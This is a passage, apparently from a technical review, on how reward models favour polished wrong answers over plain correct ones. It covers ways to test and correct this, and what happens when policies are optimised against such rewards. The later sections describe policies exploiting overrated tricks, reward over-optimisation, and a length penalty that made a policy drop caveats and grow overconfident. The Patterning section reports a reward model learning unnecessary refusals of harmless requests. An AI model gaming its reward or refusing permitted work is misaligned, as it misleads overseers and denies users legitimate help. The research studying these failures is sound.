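The models rank differently on the three tests. The small V2 model is best on the first two and second worst on the third, while InternLM2-7B-Reward is worst on JudgeBiasBench and best on the real votes. So a good score on one test of style is weak evidence of a good score on another, at least for models in this range.

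The votes record what people liked, and nobody checked whether the chosen answers were correct. Selecting pairs by a single vote also limits the scores. Suppose 70% of voters would choose the longer answer in half of all pairs, and 70% would choose the shorter one in the other half. Keeping only the pairs where the vote went to the shorter answer would retain 30% of the first group and 70% of the second, so a reward model that always sided with the majority would score 70%. If the first group were twice as large as the second, it would score 54%. Even that is far above the small V2 model's 22.9%, so a strong preference for longer, more formatted answers remains a likely explanation for its result.

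A tester can add an equal number of pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer, and report accuracy on each half, so that a model can't score well just by preferring short answers. Experts could then check the facts in a few hundred of these pairs so that the test measures correctness rather than voter preference.

### A private test set

Most of these pairs are public or come from public collections, so the next reward model may train on them. A developer who depends on a reward model should also keep a private set. About 400 prompts is a reasonable size, because with one conflict pair per prompt, the 95% interval is at most 5 points either way.

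The prompts should resemble those the reward model will score in use, and should be newer than its training data. For each prompt, the tester needs a correct and a wrong answer from the same writer, each in a plain and a polished version. That gives one Easy, two Normal and one Hard comparison. Someone has to check all four versions after rewriting, as with any conflict pair.

If everything changes at once, a fall in accuracy will be as hard to explain as the grade-school maths result. It is better to change one thing at a time:

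1. Use the new prompts, but keep the writer, the kinds of error and the styles of the public test as far as possible.
2. Have a different language model write the answers to the same prompts.
3. Put in errors of a kind that the public test lacks, such as a missing condition or a wrong unit.
4. Keep the facts in the answers and change the style, for example by adding hedges to the correct answer, citations to the wrong one, or padding to either.

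The tester should also paraphrase some pairs without adding any style, to see how many verdicts change from rewording alone. New prompts may be harder than the old ones, so it helps to run two or three other reward models on the same set and have a few people judge a sample. The developer should choose a reward model before looking at the results. Each time someone uses the set to choose between versions, it becomes less of a held-out test, and part of it needs replacing.

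| Result | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on new prompts, but other models' accuracy does not | The public score depended partly on familiar prompts | Search the training data for reworded copies |
| Accuracy falls only with a new writer | The model relies on the first writer's wording, or the new errors are harder to see | See how often people find each writer's errors |
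| Normal accuracy falls on a new kind of error | The model can't detect that error reliably | Try a judge that reasons or can look things up |
| Normal holds, Easy rises and Hard falls with a new style | The model favours that style | Test the style separately in each domain |
| Normal holds, Easy falls and Hard rises with a new style | The model penalises that style, perhaps through overcorrection | Compare short and long answers |
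| Many verdicts change in both directions after a plain paraphrase | The scores are sensitive to wording in general | See whether the changes are mostly near-ties |

If Normal accuracy falls and the gap between Easy and Hard also widens, the model is probably both missing more errors and relying more on style. If Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy all hold, the developer can trust the public score for prompts, writers, errors and styles like those in the private set. The developer still has to repeat the test during training, because a policy model that learns from the reward model's scores may start to write in ways not found in the test answers.

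## Training a reward model to put correctness before style

A developer who finds that a reward model favours polished wrong answers can change the labels, the pairs, the weight of each pair in training, or the model itself. Any of these changes can raise Hard accuracy by making correctness count for more ($d$ in the earlier estimates) or style count for less ($b$). Removing the effect of style can raise Hard accuracy only to the level of Normal accuracy, which was 71–76% for most of the models in the experiments below. Hard accuracy can rise further only if the model detects more errors or overcorrects by preferring plain answers.

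### Better labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used the standard Bradley–Terry objective and changed the data. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. Pairs that people had originally labelled went through a slower process with human checks, and most of the rest went through an automatic one.

The slower process ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model first described each pair, including the kind of task, how objective the preference was, and what to look for in a good answer. Annotators then verified a small starting set with search engines and other tools. The team used the human-verified labels, called gold, to check the reward model, and labels from language models, called silver, to train it. Each round had three steps:

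1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
2. Find gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and fetch similar unverified pairs. If the model gives the human label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, fetch eight. Otherwise fetch $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a pair at 0.6 brings in four new ones and a pair at 0.95 brings in one.
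3. Have several strong language models label the new pairs. Their prompts include similar gold pairs as examples, and the team combines repeated votes from each model and then across models.

The automatic process covered tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model from the earlier rounds agreed with a pair's existing label, the team accepted the label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair as in step 3. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. As a further filter, they kept only pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

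A filter like this can pass a bad label if the reward models favour polished answers, as the original labeller did. The model trained on gold labels offers some protection, because those labels came from people who had looked things up.

To see what the human work contributed, the team had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The team then trained a reward model on each labeled set and measured its average benchmark score.

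| What the annotators had | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The language model's description of the pair as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Search engines and other tools as well | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before annotation, the three sets produced models that differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance, and it fits the earlier evidence that raters miss many factual errors when they rely on reading alone. Labelling by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points, and showing the language models similar gold pairs added another 0.9.

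In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not raise the reward model above its starting score. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks.

These comparisons use average scores, so they don't isolate the effect on conflict pairs. The best available comparison is between the finished model and its predecessor, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which started from the same Llama model. Hard accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, Normal from 74.2% to 95.0% and Easy from 70.5% to 97.0%. Reversing the model's style preference would not by itself raise all three. But the new model was trained on over 300 times as many pairs, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data, once its quality was high enough.

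The 40M version, which was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels swapped, had even higher accuracy on Hard. This suggests that many of those pairs were originally labeled backwards.

### Pairs that separate style from correctness

Even perfect labels leave the problem unsolved if the better answer is also the more polished one in nearly every pair. A developer can then add pairs that separate the two. In the toy model from the first section, different pairs push the weights in different directions:

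| Added pair | Label | How training can lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equally correct answers in different styles | Tie | Move $w_s$ to zero |
| Correct and wrong answers in the same style | Correct answer chosen | Raise $w_c$ |
| Plain correct answer and polished wrong one | Correct answer chosen | Raise $w_c$ or lower $w_s$, even below zero |

A tie counts as half a preference in each direction, so its loss is

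$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(w_s)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-w_s)$$

which is lowest at $w_s=0$. Ties therefore can't teach the model to prefer plain answers, as conflict pairs can. Together with the original pairs, in which the sum of the weights had to be 2.20, they give the ideal solution of $w_c=2.20$ and $w_s=0$.

This works only if the model can detect correctness. If it can't, the original pairs pull $w_s$ towards 2.20 while the ties pull it towards zero. With equal numbers of each, $w_s$ settles at $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. This weakens the style preference, but the model still can't detect errors. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simple class of models, tie pairs reduce reliance on spurious features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones.

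Two methods build such pairs at scale. RRM, by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), moves answers between prompts. Some of its added pairs compare the chosen answer to a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The misplaced answer may be longer or better formatted, so the model learns not to prefer a polished answer that ignores the question. Other pairs contain two misplaced answers and count as ties, which teaches the model not to reward style alone. The method doesn't require anyone to write new answers. But its wrong answers are off topic, so the pairs teach the model to recognize relevance rather than to spot a false date in an otherwise good answer.

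Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, targets content more directly. A language model lists the qualities that should decide between answers to a prompt, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The direction of the change determines which answer is labeled better, so the pair trains the reward model to respond to that quality. Crome also adds pairs labeled as ties, in which the remaining differences shouldn't matter, for example by placing two answers under an unrelated prompt. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. However, the rewriting model can degrade only the qualities it can recognize. Wang and colleagues note that Crome's developers did not test it on RM-Bench, so it has no Hard accuracy to compare with the other remedies.

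Liu, Miao and colleagues used an adapted version of RRM to train five finished reward models further. Average Hard accuracy rose by 4.2 points, from 52.5% to 56.7%. The gain was 7.3 points in chat, 5.2 in maths, 3.3 in code and 2.6 in safety. Training instead on pairs in which a language model had changed one named style feature, such as length or confidence, raised the average by only 2.0 points. Both methods might raise accuracy more if developers used them from the start of training.

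### Reweighting the existing pairs

Patterning is based on the idea that an existing dataset contains some useful pairs and that a developer can identify them by measurement. Wang and colleagues applied it to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 74,508 preference pairs from the 2024 Skywork collection.

They first trained an ordinary reward model. They then continued with small, noisy training steps that kept it close to where it had ended, and collected 400 slightly different versions. For each version they measured the loss on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons of RM-Bench. Suppose the versions that do better on a certain training pair also tend to do better on Hard. Giving that pair more weight should then reduce the Hard loss. The measure of this effect, called a susceptibility, is

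$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the loss on one part of the benchmark, such as Hard.
- $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average loss over all the training pairs.
- The covariance is taken over the 400 versions.

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower that benchmark loss. The next step is to choose a target, $d\mu$, for how the benchmark losses should change. Wang and colleagues asked for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They calculated the weights as

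$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, which finds the smallest set of weight changes that should produce the target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and they swapped the labels on those pairs, as they did with the length-only weights described earlier. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

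These are the averages over five training runs, with the style preference $b$ estimated from Easy and Hard accuracy as before:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% | 1.00 → 0.56 |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% | 0.58 → 0.58 |
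| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% | 0.56 → −0.59 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 0.25 → −0.71 |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 0.67 → 0.23 |

Hard accuracy rose by 36 points in chat and by 0.3 points in code. Patterning didn't change the style preference in code, and easy accuracy there didn't change either. The code results therefore can't show whether removing a style preference helps a model that can't detect bugs.

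The chat results are better evidence. The model's style preference almost disappeared, but its accuracy on style-matched pairs rose by only 1.1 points, so it didn't get much better at finding factual errors. The same limit would apply in code, where the model picks the correct program in only 53% of style-matched pairs.

#### A side effect on harmless requests

Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless requests that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen answer helps with such a request and the rejected one is a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels on 27% of them, so the model was learning to prefer some unnecessary refusals.

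They tested the explanation by setting the weights of those pairs back to 1 and training again. They also trained two versions with different targets. For one, they specified Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of the five domains, giving fifteen targets. For the other, they used a gentler version of the original target that required less reweighting.

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
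|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Three targets, refusal pairs restored | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Three targets, gentler | 80.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 77.2% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Restoring the refusal pairs kept the whole gain on Hard and recovered about two thirds of the loss on harmless requests. The fifteen-target version also limited the loss on those requests, but it scored 4.3 points lower on RewardBench 2. That drop may be partly because this version swapped the labels on 18% of the training pairs.

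The susceptibilities also estimate the effect of existing counterfactual pairs. The Skywork collection includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style preferences. One of its prompts is a request for a way to reduce water pollution. The chosen answer gives one in a sentence, and the rejected answer is a long, formatted list about air pollution. On average, more weight on the OffsetBias pairs would lower the Hard loss in every domain and raise the Easy loss in every domain except code. However, these pairs already made up 11% of the training data, and the unmodified model still had a Hard accuracy of 42.4%.

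Patterning takes a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each target then needs a full training run. A developer can spread that compute across several models by reusing the weights on related ones. The weights from the nine-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. They added only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

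### Changing the model instead of the data

#### Separate scores

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs that share a network. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other to be unrelated to it, while their sum has to predict the preference labels. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other as the reward.

This removes the effect of length, but the second output doesn't necessarily measure correctness, since it can still reflect formatting or a confident tone that doesn't track length. Even an explicit correctness score may be unreliable, as the overlapping ratings of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in maths and code showed. Separating the scores makes verbosity easy to ignore, but it can't make a weak correctness rating more accurate.

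#### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model. Just before the model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They collected these representations for concise and padded versions of correct maths solutions, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, along which padded answers differ from concise ones. They then remove that part of every representation:

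$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$ the removal is complete. To remove several features at once, they make the directions perpendicular to each other and subtract each one.

The edit removes the length signal, so it can correct a bias towards either longer or shorter answers. The four newer models in the padding test penalised padding. After the edit, accuracy on padded correct solutions rose by 8 to 19 points for three of them. V2-Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2 points, which could be chance. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point for all four. The older DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on padded solutions, because it had relied on length alone to pick the correct one.

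A similar direction for hedging worked even better. Opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and this loss fell to about zero. But the change also weakened a reasonable preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones. When the three Skywork models could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one, they had preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and this fell to 55–74%.

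These edits take little compute, and the length edit only lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But some preferences don't correspond to a single removable direction. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

#### Editing the final weights

Many reward models compute the score as $w^\top h$ plus a constant, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For these models, removing a direction from $h$ has the same effect as changing $w$:

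$$w^\top h_{\text{null}} = \big(w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, makes this kind of change directly:

$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

Here $C_a$ is a direction that varies with a feature $a$, such as length or confidence, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If $C_a$ and $p$ point the same way, the two methods are identical.

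The methods differ in how they choose the edits. BiasReducer trains a small network on about 54,000 preference pairs to recognise seven style features, and derives a direction for each. It sets the strength of each edit on separate pairs, with a limit on how much ordinary accuracy may fall. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores, but not the labels, to find the features that affect the scores most, and applies up to four edits for them.

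Average Hard accuracy over five models rose by 8.3 points, about twice as much as with the RRM procedure. The average gain was 18.7 points in chat, 11.3 in code, 7.1 in maths and 5.1 in safety. In code, the largest gain took GRM-Llama3.1-8B from 32.3% to 53.8%. A model that had lost its style preference but was otherwise nearly guessing would score about the same, although the main results omit the Normal accuracy that would confirm this explanation.

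#### Suppressing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to recognisable things in the text, such as the asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown.

To find the formatting features, SteerRM used a language model to write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. It selected ten features from the first ten layers of the network that were consistently more active for the Markdown versions. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero, rebuilds the internal state from the rest, and continues the calculation.

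Across six Llama-based reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and by 10.3 at most, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points and Normal accuracy by 1.0. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the style preference $b$ fell from 0.64 to 0.41, while $d$ estimated from Easy and Hard stayed at 0.58. The edit therefore did what Sun and colleagues intended, but about two thirds of the style preference remained. One reason is that SteerRM targets only Markdown, and in one of the three comparisons used to compute Hard accuracy, neither answer contains any.

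The method requires no retraining, but it needs a sparse autoencoder for the same base model, and the results depend on the sample used to choose the features. Sun and colleagues describe 100 pairs as enough for performance comparable to the default, which is true of average accuracy. But in the Skywork model, Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points with 100 pairs, compared with 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000.

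### When the correction goes too far

In a simpler edit, Sun and colleagues also averaged the difference between the model's internal states for Markdown and plain answers, then subtracted it from the states for every answer the model scored, including plain ones. In another experiment, they took the formatting features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in a reward model from the Tulu 3 project.

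| Reward model and edit | Easy | Normal | Hard | $b$ | $d$ from Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, unedited | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Skywork, SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Skywork, average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −0.85 | 0.10 |
| Tulu 3, unedited | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3, SteerRM with its own features | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
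| Tulu 3, SteerRM with Skywork's features | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | −0.10 | 0.34 |

The subtraction brought Hard accuracy to 81.5%, close to the best models of 2025, but the resulting model strongly prefers plain answers and can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. The borrowed features raised Tulu's Hard accuracy by 28 points, a result that is easier to mistake for success because the style preference ended up near zero. But Normal accuracy fell by 10 points, which shows that the edit also removed information the model had been using to judge correctness.

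A developer can avoid much of this by increasing the strength gradually and stopping when Easy and Hard accuracy meet near the original Normal accuracy. As Sun and colleagues raised the number of suppressed features from 5 to 50, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy peaked at 30 features.

This check is important in each domain. Patterning's overall $b$ of 0.23 averages a preference for elaborate code with a preference for short refusals of harmless requests, which makes it look like a sensible partial correction. A correction can also lead a policy model to exploit a different feature, which the next section covers.

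### Tuning a remedy on its own test

Most of these methods used RM-Bench, or something very similar, before reporting a result on it. Patterning did so most directly, because its weights come from losses on the same comparisons that were later used to measure the improvement. Wang and colleagues also chose the target and strength after trying several on the benchmark. They consulted RewardBench 2 for these choices too, and acknowledge that neither benchmark was fully held out.

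The weights may suit RM-Bench's particular styles and GPT-4o's way of writing. This is a greater risk than the model memorising the answers, because the weights depend on only three or fifteen average losses, which contain little information about any single pair. A simple check would be to calculate the weights from half the prompts and measure accuracy on the other half. A stronger check would use different writers and styles for the final test.

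SteerRM gives a rough idea of how much the source of the examples can matter. In the Skywork model, features chosen from newly written pairs raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points, and features chosen from RM-Bench's own answers raised it by 13.2. The two sets shared seven of their ten features. The extra four points may come from a closer match to the test. But the choice of sample also matters among newly written pairs, where the results with 500 and 1,000 pairs differed by 2.4 points.

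BiasReducer sees the test's answers before choosing its edits, but not which answers are correct. Seeing them made little difference on RM-Bench, where a single edit chosen that way gained 6.2 points and a fixed edit chosen from the training data gained 6.6. It helped on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of real votes, where the edit chosen from the test's answers gained 15.7 points and the fixed edit gained 10.1. A developer could do the same, since unlabelled answers are easy to collect, but should then measure accuracy on prompts that weren't used to choose the edit.

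The length edit has a narrower version of the problem. Fein and colleagues built the direction from maths solutions that a Llama model had padded, and measured the main improvement on solutions that the same model had padded when given the same instruction. The small change on RewardBench 2 shows that the edit does little general harm, but it doesn't show that the edit corrects other forms of padding equally well.

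### Choosing a remedy

Developers can use Normal accuracy to decide what to try. If a model usually picks the correct answer when styles match but fails on conflict pairs, an edit or a set of tie pairs may be enough. If Normal accuracy is close to 50%, as it often is in code, the developer needs better labels, a judge that reasons, or a program that checks the answers.

The remedies can also be combined. BiasReducer raised the Hard accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B from 60.0% to 66.9%, even though that model had already been trained on the curated data. It makes sense to improve the labels first where the budget allows, and then correct any remaining style preference.

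The gains below come from different starting models and, in some cases, different ways of averaging the domains, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Data needed | Retraining | Change in Hard accuracy | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 curation | 26 million curated pairs, with human checks on some | Full | +37.2 points over its predecessor | None on Easy or Normal; lower accuracy when correct maths solutions are padded |
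| RRM procedure | Existing pairs with answers moved between prompts | Further training | +4.2 on average | Easy and Normal missing from main results |
| Pairs with one style feature changed | Rewritten answers | Further training | +2.0 on average | Easy and Normal missing from main results |
| Patterning, three targets | Existing pairs and benchmark losses | Full, after about 2,000 GPU-hours | +14.2 | Easy −14.0, Normal −1.5, RewardBench 2 −1.4 |
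| Patterning, refusal pairs restored | The same | Full | +14.6 | Easy −10.9, RewardBench 2 −1.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | The same | Full | +10.2 | Easy −5.6, RewardBench 2 −4.3 |
| Length direction removed | Concise and padded versions of correct answers | None | Tested on padded maths solutions instead | RewardBench 2 −0.8 on average |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 existing pairs, rewritten answers and unlabelled new answers | None, apart from a small added network | +8.3 on average | Easy and Normal missing from main results |
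| SteerRM | 500 pairs with and without Markdown, and a sparse autoencoder | None | +7.3 on average, +10.3 at best | Easy −5.1, Normal −1.0 on average |

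## What happens when a language model is trained against the reward

A test that uses conflict pairs shows how a reward model ranks existing answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy model samples new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, training can make that kind common even if no test pair resembles it.

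Developers usually limit how far the policy may move. They train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

- $\pi$ is the policy model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, and $r$ is the reward.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- $\beta$ is the price of moving.

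The policy with the highest value of this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers uses a trick that the reward model overrates, and these answers score 4 points more than all others. If $\beta$ is 0.5, full optimisation multiplies their odds by $e^{8}$, or about 2,981, and raises their share from 0.1% to 75%. A fixed test with 1,000 pairs might contain one or two such answers, which would hardly affect the measured accuracy. Best-of-N also raises their share, but more slowly, because it can select one only if the sample contains one. That happens about 1.6% of the time with 16 answers and 40% of the time with 512.

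Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. In the example, this would raise the trick's share to 99.99%.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench accuracy of four ordinary Tulu reward models, which they had also compared with implicit rewards, with the performance of policies trained against them on maths, code and safety tasks. Each reward model had learned from about 60,000 pairs. An earlier project had trained the policies, one per reward model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers used Hard accuracy as the predictor for maths and safety, and Normal accuracy for code because code answers tend to share a style. The correlation with policy performance was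 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench accuracy and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for accuracy on the original RewardBench.

This is weak evidence. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, which would be four reward models in each of three domains. If those points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so RM-Bench may not be the better predictor. Points that share a reward model aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Choosing between Hard and Normal accuracy by domain may also have inflated RM-Bench's correlation.

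Even a firm correlation with Hard accuracy would be difficult to interpret. The Tulu model trained on Nectar, for example, had high Hard accuracy in maths mostly because it preferred plain answers.

The same four policies were also evaluated on a chat test that can adjust its scores for length and Markdown. Policies trained against reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat depended less on style for their scores. One would expect this if a policy picks up its reward model's style preferences, but again there are only four cases.

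Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N with much more data. An eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including maths, programming and factual recall, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose. Of the benchmark's six parts, Factuality predicted the results best, which suggests that detecting errors is useful well beyond questions of fact. But best-of-16 is fairly mild optimisation, and the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

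The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged close to 60.3.

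Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Their developers had built them from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu 3 series. Both series start from the same base model, so a fairly small difference between the starting models was enough to prevent most of the improvement. Policies also did worse when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat a successful reward model's training recipe on their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show whether the policies got worse with further training.

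Lamparth and colleagues report that in a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, the scores provide little signal for training, even when they rank the answers correctly.

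### When more candidates make the answer worse

Developers can look for over-optimisation without training by raising N in best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampling up to 512 answers per question. It mainly used an older reward model, OASST, and counted an answer as right only if it reached the correct result. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at the best value of N and at N = 512, including results for a remedy explained below.

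| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K fell by almost 8 points from its peak. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, fell almost to zero. Training against two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, produced the same rise and fall on GSM8K and worse results than OASST. Both had roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, so a respectable benchmark score did not prevent the decline.

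One of the failures is close to a natural conflict pair. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond and David is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The reward model ranked a wrong answer at or near the top of 1,000 candidates. That answer works through four numbered steps but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. On another question, the reward model ranked a short correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

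The remedy lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so its error can serve as a penalty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^{2}$$

Here $T$ is the internal representation, $P$ is the network's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the laundry answer dropped to 996th place and the short correct solution rose to first.

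Larger predictor networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but the method selected fewer correct answers with them, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Predicting a random network's features worked much worse than predicting the reward model's.

At N = 512, adding the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. Stopping at the best N without a penalty would give 79.3%, but finding that N requires questions with known answers, whereas the penalty can be trained on unlabelled ones.

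The penalty measures how familiar an answer is, not whether it is correct. It helps if the policy's ordinary answers are often right, or at least follow the required format, which the laundry answer did not. On the two harder tests, selecting answers by familiarity alone worked better than also using the reward model. But this rule would probably pass over a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

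### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Training against a corrected reward can also cause a problem that the original reward did not have. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To shorten the answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

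$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They tried $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each value.

| Measurement after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
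| How often a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But the language model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

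Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the change. Training for 600 steps against one of the best available reward models therefore neither harmed nor improved the policy's factual accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Caveats take up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. When length is penalized, a policy can therefore drop caveats to save tokens with little loss of reward. In general, removing one feature from a reward can push the policy towards other features correlated with it.

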